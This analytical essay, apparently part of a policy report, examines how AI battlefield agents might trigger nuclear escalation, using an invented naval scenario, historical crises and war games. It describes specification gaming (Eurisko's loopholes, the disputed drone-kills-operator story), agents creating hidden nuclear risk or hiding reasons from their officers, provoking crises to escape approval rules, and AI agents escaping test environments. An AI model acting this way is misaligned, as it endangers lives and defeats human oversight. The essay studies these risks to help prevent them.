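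Rewarding the agent for ending the war quickly has a similar effect. Suppose there is no deadline, and the agent earns 100 points for opening the strait, minus a penalty for each day it takes. The steady attack now succeeds eventually, after a little over eleven days on average. If the penalty is one point a day, the steady attack averages 89 points and the gambit, which earns nothing when it fails, averages 78. If the penalty is three points a day, the steady attack averages 66 and the gambit 73, so the agent switches to the gambit. Arden has good reasons to want a short war, since every day of fighting kills people. But a deadline and a daily penalty both favour plans that could succeed quickly, and those may be the plans that frighten Velia most. Some language models have escalated sharply in simulated crises when they faced a deadline.

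### Winning moves that nobody expected

An old program called Eurisko gives some reason to doubt that Arden's officers could foresee such a gambit and forbid it in advance. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, used it to design fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players spent a trillion imaginary credits on up to 100 ships. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) says that the game's designers had run their own computer model, which convinced them that about 20 huge ships made the best fleet. Most entrants in the 1981 tournament brought similar fleets.

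Eurisko also started from such a fleet. It altered the design, fought simulated battles between the versions, and drew rules of thumb from the results. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (George Johnson, 1984) puts the number of battles at about 10,000. The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost about 15 ships and sank only 5, but when the enemy was down to its last ship, Eurisko's side still had 46. Several opponents resigned during the first or second round of combat, and one resigned without firing a shot.

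The fleet also included a tiny unarmed boat that almost nothing could hit. Eurisko had found the idea by accident, when a lifeboat outlasted the rest of its fleet in a simulated battle. In the final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that this boat could hold the line alone whenever the other ships needed to withdraw for repairs. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

The organizers changed the rules for 1982 to ban such designs. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet. Eurisko won again, and the organizers told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

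This example supports only limited conclusions. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit, because he went through the program's results about every twelve hours of running time and removed ideas he thought were bad. He also wrote that Eurisko had found loopholes in a rulebook, with little application to real naval design. For example, under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

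Still, a battlefield agent would probably do much of its practice in simulated wars, because real ones are rare, and any simulation leaves things out. If Arden's leaves out what Velia's leader thinks when a radar stops working, then plans that terrify Velia carry no penalty in practice battles, and an agent that searches widely will tend to find them. Lenat's nightly runs also suggest that close supervision may not prevent this. He inspected the program's work closely but kept the loopholes because he wanted to win the tournament.

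A better-known story about a machine finding an unwelcome way to win describes a simulation that never took place. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a simulated drone assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had to approve each attack. As PolitiFact recounts the story, the drone attacked the operator for refusing permission. After being trained not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

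The story spread around the world within days. An Air Force spokesperson then said that the service had run no such simulation, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, as saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real system behaves. It follows the same logic as the table, with the operator's life in place of the nuclear risk. The drone gains points for destroying missile sites and loses none for killing its operator. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting a stated goal in a way its designers did not want.

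### Fear as a way to win

An agent that picks the gambit would lose nothing if the nuclear risk disappeared, but an agent can also choose a plan because of that risk, using it to frighten the other side into giving way. Schelling compared this to a passenger rocking a boat to frighten the others in it. Governments have used this kind of pressure on each other, and it can work. It is unclear how much risk an agent would create.

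Suppose Arden's agent can create a 5% risk of nuclear use, at which Velia gives up the strait half the time, or a 10% risk, at which Velia gives it up 70% of the time. If a victory counts only when no nuclear weapon is used, the agent's chance of winning is 95% of 50%, or 47.5%, at the lower risk and 90% of 70%, or 63%, at the higher one, so it chooses the higher one. A government that thought nuclear use only four times as bad as winning the strait is good would stop at 5%. A government with a more typical aversion to nuclear war would choose neither risk. The agent would also stop eventually, because beyond some level of risk it would lose more victories to nuclear use than it gained from extra surrenders, but that level is well above the one at which its government would stop.

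The agent is also badly placed to bargain. A government that frightens an opponent on purpose normally explains what would make it stop. If the agent raises the danger without telling anyone, Velia's leader has no demand to accept. Arden's diplomats can't offer to lower the danger, because they don't know that their own side is creating it. If Velia asks them what Arden wants, they may honestly answer that it wants nothing beyond the strait and has no plan to threaten anyone's nuclear forces. After seeing the damage, Velia's officers would have good reason to think this a lie. They might pull the fleet back, as the agent intends, or decide that a disarming attack is under way.

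The level of risk in a crisis is hard to control. In War on the Rocks in 2022, James Johnson applied Schelling's ideas to AI and argued that faster decisions, dual-use technology and false information make crises more subject to chance. If so, an agent that aims for a 5% risk could easily create a 15% risk and have no way of finding out.

### When a crisis serves the agent's goal

Strategists worried about catalytic war, in which a third party provokes a war between two others, long before they worried about AI. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some feared that a small nuclear power would start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Johnson's *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) cites a definition from a 1962 article by Donald Kobe, in which a small state attacks one of the great powers, the victim blames the other, and each retaliates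 in turn. The term comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction and is left unchanged. The small state likewise hopes to come through the war unchanged, and to be much stronger relative to the two ruined superpowers.

Critics found this implausible. A small state that tried it would have to keep the plot secret to survive, because either superpower would almost certainly destroy its leadership on discovering it. Washington and Moscow also improved their warning systems and their communications with each other, which made the plan even less likely to work. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) acknowledges that no catalytic nuclear war has ever occurred.

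Johnson thinks the idea deserves another look because terrorists and other non-state groups may care less about survival, and because they no longer need a bomb if they can manipulate the information that leaders rely on. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious and the dispute went no further, but the two countries were not in a crisis with each other at the time.

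A group could also deceive both sides at once, so that each believed the other had attacked it. Johnson expects AI to make such deceptions cheaper and harder to spot. They would be more likely to succeed if officers had more data than they could check, if automated systems passed errors along, and if there were more nuclear-armed rivals, since that would mean more pairs of states that expect the worst of each other. In these scenarios, people use AI as a tool. A review published by the Arms Control Association describes Johnson's later book, *AI and the Bomb*, as also having non-nuclear states or non-state groups use AI to start a war among nuclear-armed states.

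In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda (2026) proposes that the third party might not be human. Panda considers AI systems that earn enough to pay for their own computing and keep running without human involvement. Such a system would be hard to shut down because it would not run in one known data centre belonging to one company. It could contribute to a nuclear war without access to nuclear weapons or the systems that control them.

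The most specific motive Panda suggests involves computing power. If two nuclear-armed rivals both began to regulate advanced AI, and their rules threatened the machines an AI system runs on, the system might benefit from a crisis between them. Panda accepts that a reasonably well-aligned agent should not aim at nuclear war. He worries more that ordinary-sounding goals, such as getting more computing power or competing with other AI systems, could lead there indirectly. He adds that even a state that detected the system at work might, out of fear, believe its rival controlled the system. The article is openly speculative, and its subtitle includes the phrase "humor me for a second". It shows that the old definition of catalytic war can include an AI system, but not that such a system exists or would behave this way.

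Arden's agent is a more ordinary candidate. It doesn't need to earn money or hide, because Arden pays for it and has already armed it. It would also need a different motive, and Arden could accidentally give it at least two. Suppose the agent must get human approval for every target while the fighting stays limited, but Arden plans to waive this rule if Velia puts its nuclear forces on alert. The agent is more likely to open the strait on time without the rule, so a Velian nuclear alert would help it reach its goal, even though no one at headquarters thought of the waiver as a reward.

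The other motive could come from a carelessly worded objective. If Arden scores the agent on whether the fighting has stopped by a certain date, a ceasefire counts as a success however it comes about. One nuclear explosion at sea might shock both governments into stopping. In the earlier table, nuclear use was at worst an obstacle to the agent's objective, but under this score it could be a way to achieve it. An agent with no better plan would then have a reason to bring it about.

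### How well the argument holds up

A nuclear war would destroy the power stations, networks and data centres that AI systems run on, and kill the people who give them their tasks. This is a strong objection to the idea of an agent that wants a large nuclear war. It applies most to Panda's self-sustaining system, which needs customers, electricity and working banks to cover its costs. At most, such a system would want a crisis that stopped short of war.

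The objection is weaker for the agent in the strait. A tactical weapon used against a fleet might leave every computer in Arden running. An agent that Arden scores on ten days of fighting also gains nothing from existing after that, unless its training has given it some further goal. And an agent that picks the gambit is accepting what it forecasts as a 6% chance of nuclear use, not choosing nuclear war over survival. It has already accounted for the cases in which nuclear use would make it lose the strait.

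Deliberately provoking a leader is also difficult. The agent has to predict what one frightened person will do in a situation that hardly anyone has faced, and it has very little evidence to learn from, since the only nuclear attacks in war took place in 1945. A careful agent that knew its forecasts were poor would avoid plans that depended on them. This makes successful manipulation less likely, but a failed attempt can still end in the nuclear use that the agent meant to stop short of.

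Searching through many plans makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose the agent estimates how Velia would respond to a thousand ways of frightening it, and some estimates are too high and others too low. The plan that looks best will tend to be one the agent has overrated. An agent that merely tolerates nuclear risk doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't need to forecast the leader's decision. It would still pick the gambit if the nuclear column in the table were blank.

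Human staff might stop any of these plans. Officers would probably notice a move that made sense only as a provocation and ask what it was for. An agent that meant to frighten Velia without permission, or to cause a nuclear alert so that it could escape a rule, would usually have to hide its reasons from its own side. It would need both the ability to deceive trained officers and some tendency to do so. Panda cites AI agents that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 as signs that goal-driven systems can behave in surprising ways, but leaves open whether those incidents show misalignment.

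The agent would not have to disguise the gambit, because it is a recognizable naval plan and has the best chance of success on the list. Officers who asked about nuclear risk might get an honest answer of 6% and refuse. But they may never ask, particularly if they approve the agent's moves one at a time. They also have the same ten days to open the strait, so they have some of the same reasons as the agent to prefer an 80% chance of success to a 60% chance. Most officers, however, would also fear nuclear war, even if their orders didn't mention it.

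Of the three cases, the agent that tolerates nuclear risk as a side effect requires the fewest assumptions. Arden has to leave nuclear use out of the score, a dangerous plan has to offer better odds than the safe ones, and the staff has to fail to stop it. The first would be an easy mistake, because "open the strait within ten days and lose few ships" already looks like a complete order. An agent that uses fear must also be able to predict Velia's leader, or believe that it can, and must usually hide what it is doing from its own officers. An agent that seeks a crisis needs nearly all of that, plus a goal that the crisis would serve.

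## What past crises and wars show

Arden and Velia are invented, so they can show how a conventional move might lead to nuclear use but not how likely that is. Real crises are better evidence. People made the decisions in all of them, but ship captains, pilots and regional commanders resemble a battlefield agent in that they choose their own actions under orders someone else wrote beforehand. Their record helps show whether this latitude creates nuclear danger and what has kept that danger from ending in a launch.

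### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left their Arctic base for Cuba. Each carried one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Later that month the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. The US Navy began hunting the submarines without knowing they carried nuclear torpedoes.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States wanted to find Soviet submarines without sinking them. On 23 October, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the navy to signal them to surface and identify themselves. The signal was a series of practice depth charges, explosives the size of hand grenades. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, quote Robert Kennedy's recollection that the minutes McNamara spent reviewing the charges were "the time of greatest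 worry" for his brother, President John F. Kennedy. Although the president saw the danger, the procedure went ahead. The United States sent Moscow an explanation of the signal, but the Soviet captains said in later interviews that they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group at George Washington University.

On 27 October, American destroyers surrounded the submarine B-59. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, describes heat of 45 to 50°C, air so bad that men fainted, and explosions that felt like a sledgehammer on a metal barrel (*Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, National Security Archive). After about four hours, a stronger explosive went off, which an American crew may have improvised. John Peterson, an officer on one of the destroyers, told a conference in 2002 that his shipmates resented being limited to practice charges.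 He said they pushed live hand grenades into toilet roll tubes, which held the pins down until the cardboard fell apart deep underwater.

Accounts differ on what happened next. Orlov says the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow, thought war might have started, and ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. He then consulted two other officers and decided to surface. The National Security Archive (2022) places the crisis later, after B-59 had surfaced to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above its conning tower, blinded the men there with searchlights and fired more than 300 cannon shells around it. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said that Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but that a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of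 staff, was still on the tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Arkhipov was on the tower, unlike Orlov and Ketov, but in his only known public account he did not mention a nuclear order or his own part in stopping one, saying only that a captain in that position could have dived by instinct and then assumed he was at war. Burr and Blanton report that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky gave the order Orlov describes. There is therefore good evidence that a frightened captain mistook signals for an attack, but much weaker evidence that he ordered a nuclear launch.

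It is also unclear what the rules allowed him to do. The National Security Archive describes spoken instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack put a hole in the submarine. But on another submarine, B-130, the officer guarding the nuclear torpedo said he could not arm it without permission from headquarters. The captain had ordered it prepared, apparently to impress the Communist Party's representative on board. Orlov himself thought an accident was more likely than an unauthorized launch.

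The destroyer crews had a cautious order and mostly followed it. The order was still dangerous because the people who wrote it did not know about the torpedoes and wrongly assumed that the Soviet captains could recognize the signal. An AI agent in command of those destroyers could have obeyed the order perfectly and frightened Savitsky just as much, though it might not have added the grenades, which the crew used out of resentment. Arkhipov needed only a minute or two to see that the shells were missing on purpose. Arden's agent, by striking three radars at once, would have left no time for that.

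### A spy plane off course

On the same day, an American pilot, Charles Maultsby, took off from Alaska in a U-2 spy plane to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. He was supposed to turn back at the North Pole. Dobbs (2008), a journalist who reconstructed the flight from documents and the pilot's unpublished journals, writes that the northern lights hid the stars Maultsby was steering by. He ended up over the Chukotka peninsula, more than a thousand miles off course. At least six Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down but could not climb to within 10,000 feet of his plane.

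Alaska's air defences sent up two F-102 fighters to protect him. A few days earlier, technicians had replaced the fighters' conventional missiles with nuclear ones, as standing procedure required at that level of alert. Only the president was supposed to authorize the use of these missiles, but each pilot sat alone and could fire one by pushing a few buttons. One of them, Leon Schmutz, was 26 and not long out of flight school. He had no other weapon, and he wondered what he would do if he met the Soviet fighters.

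Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bomber force, had been following Maultsby all along by listening to Soviet radar operators. McNamara learned that the plane was missing at 1:41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after it entered Soviet airspace. He then learned that another U-2 had left on the same route. The next day, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that his forces could easily have taken the intruder for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2008).

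Nobody had decided to fly a spy plane into the Soviet Union that day or to send nuclear weapons after it. The plane was on a scientific mission that no one had thought to cancel, and the alert procedure had armed the fighters with nuclear weapons regardless of what else they might have to do. Each routine made some sense on its own. The two sides avoided a clash largely because the Soviet fighters could not fly high enough and the American and Soviet fighters never met.

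Human judgment had a clearer effect in Washington. That same day, Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down a different U-2 without Moscow's approval. The U.S. State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* show that the heads of the American armed services were pressing for a full-scale attack on Cuba within two days. But when their chairman asked whether they should destroy one anti-aircraft missile site in response, the air force chief, Curtis LeMay, said no, because they had "little to gain and a lot to lose". The army chief feared that Khrushchev might fire a nuclear missile. The chairman objected that they had earlier recommended retaliation if a U-2 was shot down, though the notes indicate that he may have misremembered. An AI agent with a standing order to attack any site that fired on American aircraft would have acted without this second discussion.

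On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five missiles were coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The incident shows how a warning system can fail and how one person can correct the error, but it offers little evidence about conventional attacks because there was no military move for Petrov to misread.

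### The plan to hunt missile submarines

In the 1980s the US Navy planned to do deliberately what American forces had done unknowingly in 1962, which was to threaten submarines carrying nuclear weapons. *U.S. Naval Strategy in the 1980s* (Hattendorf and Swartz, 2008) reprints a January 1986 article by Admiral James Watkins, the navy's chief, about how it would fight a conventional war with the Soviet Union. American forces would sink Soviet submarines, including those carrying ballistic missiles. Watkins reasoned that every loss would shift the nuclear balance towards the United States and make nuclear use less attractive to Moscow. He also intended the shift to press Soviet leaders to end the war.

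The navy's strategy resembles that of the agent that uses fear to win, except that the navy announced it. Critics asked why Moscow would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The navy replied in *The Maritime Strategy Question and Answer Book*, prepared for such critics, that escalation "would serve no useful Soviet purpose". It added that the Soviet Union would lose the submarines gradually, so the losses were unlikely to look like preparation for an American first strike, and that the Soviet Union also planned conventional attacks on nuclear forces.

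Posen, whose theory of inadvertent escalation grew partly out of this problem, disagreed. In *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, an interview with Filipoff, he says that attacks on the missile submarines would have turned the conventional phase of the war into "the first phase of a counterforce nuclear attack". He thought the Soviet Union might have fired a nuclear weapon as a warning to back off. He would have protected Atlantic shipping with barriers of ships, submarines and sensors further south, and kept the attack on the missile submarines in reserve. In CIMSEC's *Mike McDevitt on the Strategic Studies Group and Connecting Strategy with Programming*, retired rear admiral Mike McDevitt also calls the campaign "strategically dangerous".

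The navy had one good argument, which came from a memorandum by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that advises it. The memorandum concluded that Watkins's article "almost certainly came as no surprise to the Soviets", who had probably been preparing for such a campaign for well over a decade. If Soviet leaders already expected the US Navy to hunt their missile submarines in any war, they would have learned less about American intentions from the first sinking than Velia learned from a radar strike. But each submarine lost would still have increased the use-or-lose pressure.

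The war never came, so nobody knows who was right. As Posen puts it, "we never ran the experiment". The plan is still useful evidence of what military staffs produce. Experienced officers spent years on it, tested it in war games and exercises, and knew exactly which submarines carried nuclear missiles. They put those submarines on the target list anyway, because sinking them looked like a good way to win. According to the question book, the navy's chief had approved the strategy. The Joint Chiefs and the defence secretary's office had not formally approved it, though the book claims it followed their guidance.

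Posen worried most about what would happen before the war. Submarines are easiest to follow as they leave port, so he feared that the navy would press to send its attack submarines north during a crisis. An agent scored on sinking submarines would gain the same advantage by moving early.

### Ukraine's attacks on radars and bombers

The next cases are attacks on nuclear-related forces. In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones hit a radar station at Armavir in southern Russia, and satellite images showed damage to one of its two large radars. A few days later, a drone attacked another station at Orsk, near Kazakhstan, where the damage was less clear. Both stations are used to detect ballistic missiles, so these were real-life versions of the attack on the coastal radar.

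An American official told reporters that Washington worried Russia might think its ability to deter a nuclear attack was weakening. The official said the radars had played no part in the war in Ukraine, but a Ukrainian official said Russia used them to watch for Ukrainian drones and missiles. Outside analysts disagreed about how much of a nearby battlefield a radar designed to spot distant ballistic missiles could see. The strikes arguably met one of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's 2020 nuclear policy, which was an attack on military sites that would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces.

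Russia did not use nuclear weapons, and it is hard to trace any nuclear signal to the radar strikes. Its forces were practising the use of tactical nuclear weapons at the time, but Moscow had already announced that exercise on 6 May in response to Western statements about the war. In November 2024 Russia broadened its published nuclear policy to treat aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack by both if a nuclear state supports it. That change followed months of argument over Western missiles, so the strikes were at most one of its causes.

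On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones that its security service, the SBU, had smuggled into Russia in trucks and parked near the bases. The SBU said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, including Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Russia admitted that aircraft had caught fire at two bases, and a deputy foreign minister later said they were damaged and would be repaired.

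As a battlefield agent, the AI software had discretion over only the last part of a flight. The SBU said that operators flew the drones remotely and that when some lost their signal, the software took over and completed the attack along a planned route. Outsiders have not been able to establish how many drones did this or how well the software worked. Nothing published suggests that AI planned the operation or chose to attack strategic bombers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said people had prepared the operation for more than eighteen months and that he had supervised it himself.

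Keith Kellogg, then President Donald Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking part of a country's nuclear forces raises the risk because nobody can be sure how the country will respond. Trump said Vladimir Putin had told him "very strongly" that Russia would have to reply. Russia replied with a wave of conventional missiles and drones against Ukrainian cities.

Russia had good reasons to hold back in both cases, none of which applied to Velia. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not follow the attacks with a disarming strike. Most of Russia's warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not hit. Russia had also been using the bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Ukraine had an obvious motive for attacking them other than nuclear disarmament.

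### Four days between India and Pakistan

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was a harder test because both countries have nuclear weapons. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave the armed forces "complete operational freedom" to choose the method, targets and timing of India's response. On 7 May they struck nine sites that India said belonged to militant groups.

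This freedom had limits. An Indian defence attaché later said that India lost aircraft because political leaders had initially barred attacks on Pakistan's military bases and air defences. The Indian embassy said the press had taken the remarks out of context. India has admitted losing some aircraft, though not the number Pakistan claims. After the first day the restraint weakened. Both sides sent drones and missiles across the border, and on 10 May Indian missiles hit several Pakistani airbases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

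That morning, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls its nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said no such meeting had taken place or was planned. The announcement may have been a nuclear signal that Pakistan quickly withdrew, or simply confusion. By evening, India and Pakistan had agreed to a ceasefire. Trump credits American pressure and his trade threats, while India says the two armies settled it directly. India has also denied reports that it struck Kirana Hills, a suspected nuclear storage site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign of a radiation leak.

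Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said that July that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile flying towards Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. If that figure is roughly right, no one had time to ask India what it was doing. As a politician, though, Sanaullah had reasons to dramatize the moment, and Pakistan could have waited for the missile to land before responding.

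### What can be learned from crises that ended well

The cases from 1962 support the worry about latitude. Crews, pilots and distant headquarters created nuclear dangers that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had chosen, often while following instructions. The recent attacks are weaker evidence on that point, because political leaders approved at least the bomber raid and the Indian campaign. They are more useful for judging nuclear thresholds. That record is reassuring, because no country responded with nuclear weapons when drones and missiles hit early-warning radars, strategic bombers and a base beside a nuclear headquarters.

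This record does not fit a simple version of the theory, in which any attack on nuclear-related equipment is likely to bring nuclear use. Thresholds seem to be higher than that, or at least more flexible than official policies suggest. But in the more careful version, the danger is greatest when a state fears losing its ability to retaliate, and no state came close to that in 2024 or 2025. The war over Taiwan that Talmadge describes would put much more pressure on the threshold.

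Four attacks are also too few to rule out a serious risk. Suppose that Armavir, Orsk, the bomber raid and Nur Khan each carried an independent 6% chance of nuclear use, the figure for the gambit in the earlier table. There would be a 78% chance that all four passed without nuclear use. Even at a 20% risk each, that chance would be 41%. Four safe outcomes would be surprising only if the risk were much higher, such as 50% each, which would make the chance of all four about 6%.

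The absence of nuclear use since 1945 is real evidence that leaders are reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even allowing for survivorship bias. In the extreme form of that bias, a nuclear war would leave no one to write its history, so historians could only ever find narrow escapes, however dangerous the past had been. Most of these cases don't fit that extreme form, because historians would very probably know if Savitsky had fired his torpedo or Russia had used one tactical weapon.

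The bias does more to distort explanations of why crises ended well. Arkhipov's calm appears to have been decisive, but it cannot be checked against a similar crisis that ended in nuclear use, because there is none. Most officers in his place might have calmed the captain, Savitsky, or Savitsky might have stopped on his own once he reached the torpedo room. Without failures to study, it is hard to know which human safeguards an AI agent would need to reproduce.

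Secrecy biases the record in the other direction by hiding close calls. In December 1962, the submarine commanders drafted a report for Moscow on their mission. It does not mention the incident on B-59, according to the National Security Archive, and the commanders tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. If something similar happened in a Russian or Pakistani command post in 2024 or 2025, the public probably would not know yet.

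## War games with human players and automated forces

Real crises are rare, governments hide parts of them, and no AI agent has yet run a military campaign in one. War games let researchers simulate such a crisis and watch how people respond. In an interview for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a war game designer says the games combine human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Often, about a dozen officials or experts play one country's leaders, reading reports of a crisis, deciding what to do, and then learning how the other side has responded.

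Games like this are best at showing how people reason. Panda and Reddie argue that the reasons behind a decision are as valuable as the decision, particularly when researchers run a game only once or twice (*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, 2026). In a debriefing, players can explain which intelligence reports they ignored, or how arguing as a team made them more or less aggressive.

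War games can't show how likely nuclear use is. The organizers choose events that will force hard decisions, so a game that opens with a warship adrift among hostile vessels can't show how often that would happen. Players also know that nobody will die, and Panda and Reddie mention anecdotal evidence that people in war games overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns analysts not to study deterrence or escalation control with games designed to simulate combat, because political questions need different information. CSIS avoided some of these problems by designing its 2023 game as a randomized trial, but such a trial only measures a difference between groups of players, not the probability of a war.

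### The blockade nobody understood

RAND, an American research organization, ran one of the earlier games about automated forces and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all fielded large numbers of AI-directed systems. Junichi Fukuda described the game move by move in a December 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan. The Chinese side left many battlefield decisions to AI but had crews on many of its vessels. The American and Japanese side kept people in charge of most decisions and relied more on unmanned craft.

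The game began when China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The American side used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system, but this did little harm because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on Laoshi. The United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to work without human approval, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not understand the point of the blockade, which failed.

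China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in harbour, and an unmanned cargo ship was lost. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The American and Japanese side judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the Senkakus. The fleets took casualties and withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The Americans said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

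RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but other causes are easier to see in Fukuda's account. The Americans could not work out what the blockade was for. The Chinese side may have thought it risked little by destroying uncrewed machines, but each loss drew a stronger response. The side that had kept people in charge then deliberately made the first move that killed anyone.

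Laoshi was fictional, so someone had to invent what China's AI would do. The blockade is useful evidence of how people react when an AI's plan makes no sense to them, but not of what a real system would plan.

According to Fukuda, RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can stop to think and no crews die. The reverse arrangement, with machines deciding and crews exposed, is more dangerous, and it is roughly how China fought. But China also came out ahead, choosing when to escalate while the more careful side reacted. A government that studied this result might well delegate more to its machines.

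Players also tried to signal resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. The exercise near the Senkakus suggests a weakness in this approach. A ship whose missile defences can fire without approval looks the same from outside as one whose defences need it, so the signal works only if the opponent learns about the setting and believes it.

RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. That forecast predates today's language models, which can understand a diplomatic note. But understanding the note would not by itself make Arden's agent slow down.

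### A malfunction near Taiwan

A Hoover Institution war game in autumn 2025 gave players a choice that armed forces may soon face. Political staffers and China specialists in Washington played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, who had to advise President Xi Jinping. The journalist Joshua Keating took part and described the game for Vox in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026).

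In the scenario, set in May 2026, the United States had promised Taiwan new missiles, China had begun massive exercises, and an American aircraft carrier had arrived with Australian and Japanese forces. A Chinese maritime militia had fired on an American helicopter, causing no casualties. The commander of the Chinese naval force asked to switch on an AI hub that would coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The hub could tell friend from foe and fire at threats faster than any human, but it had never been used in combat and had reached only 95% accuracy in tests.

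After a tense discussion, Keating's group agreed to switch the hub on but required a human order before it fired. A few days later in the game, the hub malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel, killing a number of Americans. Politicians in Washington demanded retaliation. American ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that President Donald Trump was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there.

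The organizers had written the malfunction into their script, so the game isn't evidence that an AI system would start the shooting. The script also defeated the players' main precaution, because the hub fired in a mode that was supposed to need a human order. In a real fleet, a software fault might bypass the approval step or a hurried officer might approve the wrong target, and these failures would need different remedies.

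The players' own choices are better evidence. According to Keating, every group kept the hub in the mode that required human approval, however dangerous the crisis became and despite assurances that the hub was reliable. By contrast, RAND's players had been willing to use greater autonomy to show resolve.

A simple calculation supports the Hoover players' caution. If 95% accuracy means the hub misjudges one contact in twenty, independently each time, it has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 20 contacts. If an officer catches nine in ten mistakes, the chance that at least one gets past the officer falls to about 10%. If the officer has only seconds per decision and catches only half the mistakes, the chance is about 40%. Few of these mistakes would mean firing on an American ship, but a single such attack was enough in that crisis.

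Real commanders might not be as careful. Keating's group discussed the hub in a relaxed setting, not under missile attack. They were also Washington insiders guessing how Chinese leaders would think.

### Telling a malfunction from an attack

Keating's group knew that the hub had malfunctioned because the game gave them that information. A real American president would see a damaged ship and dead sailors, and hear the Chinese government insist that it had not meant to shoot. China could try to prove this by sharing the hub's records, but that would show an enemy how its fleet defends itself.

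*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise run four times with different participants, who played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a massive cyberattack had hit the country, and the government was struggling to find out who was responsible. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive had carried out the attack. Many participants then doubted that the country had the means to respond.

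These participants learned the cause from an update rather than working it out themselves, and they said that in a real crisis they would need a much faster way to trace an attack. Velia's leader has ten minutes to decide and can't count on such an update, and even a correct one would not restore Velia's radar.

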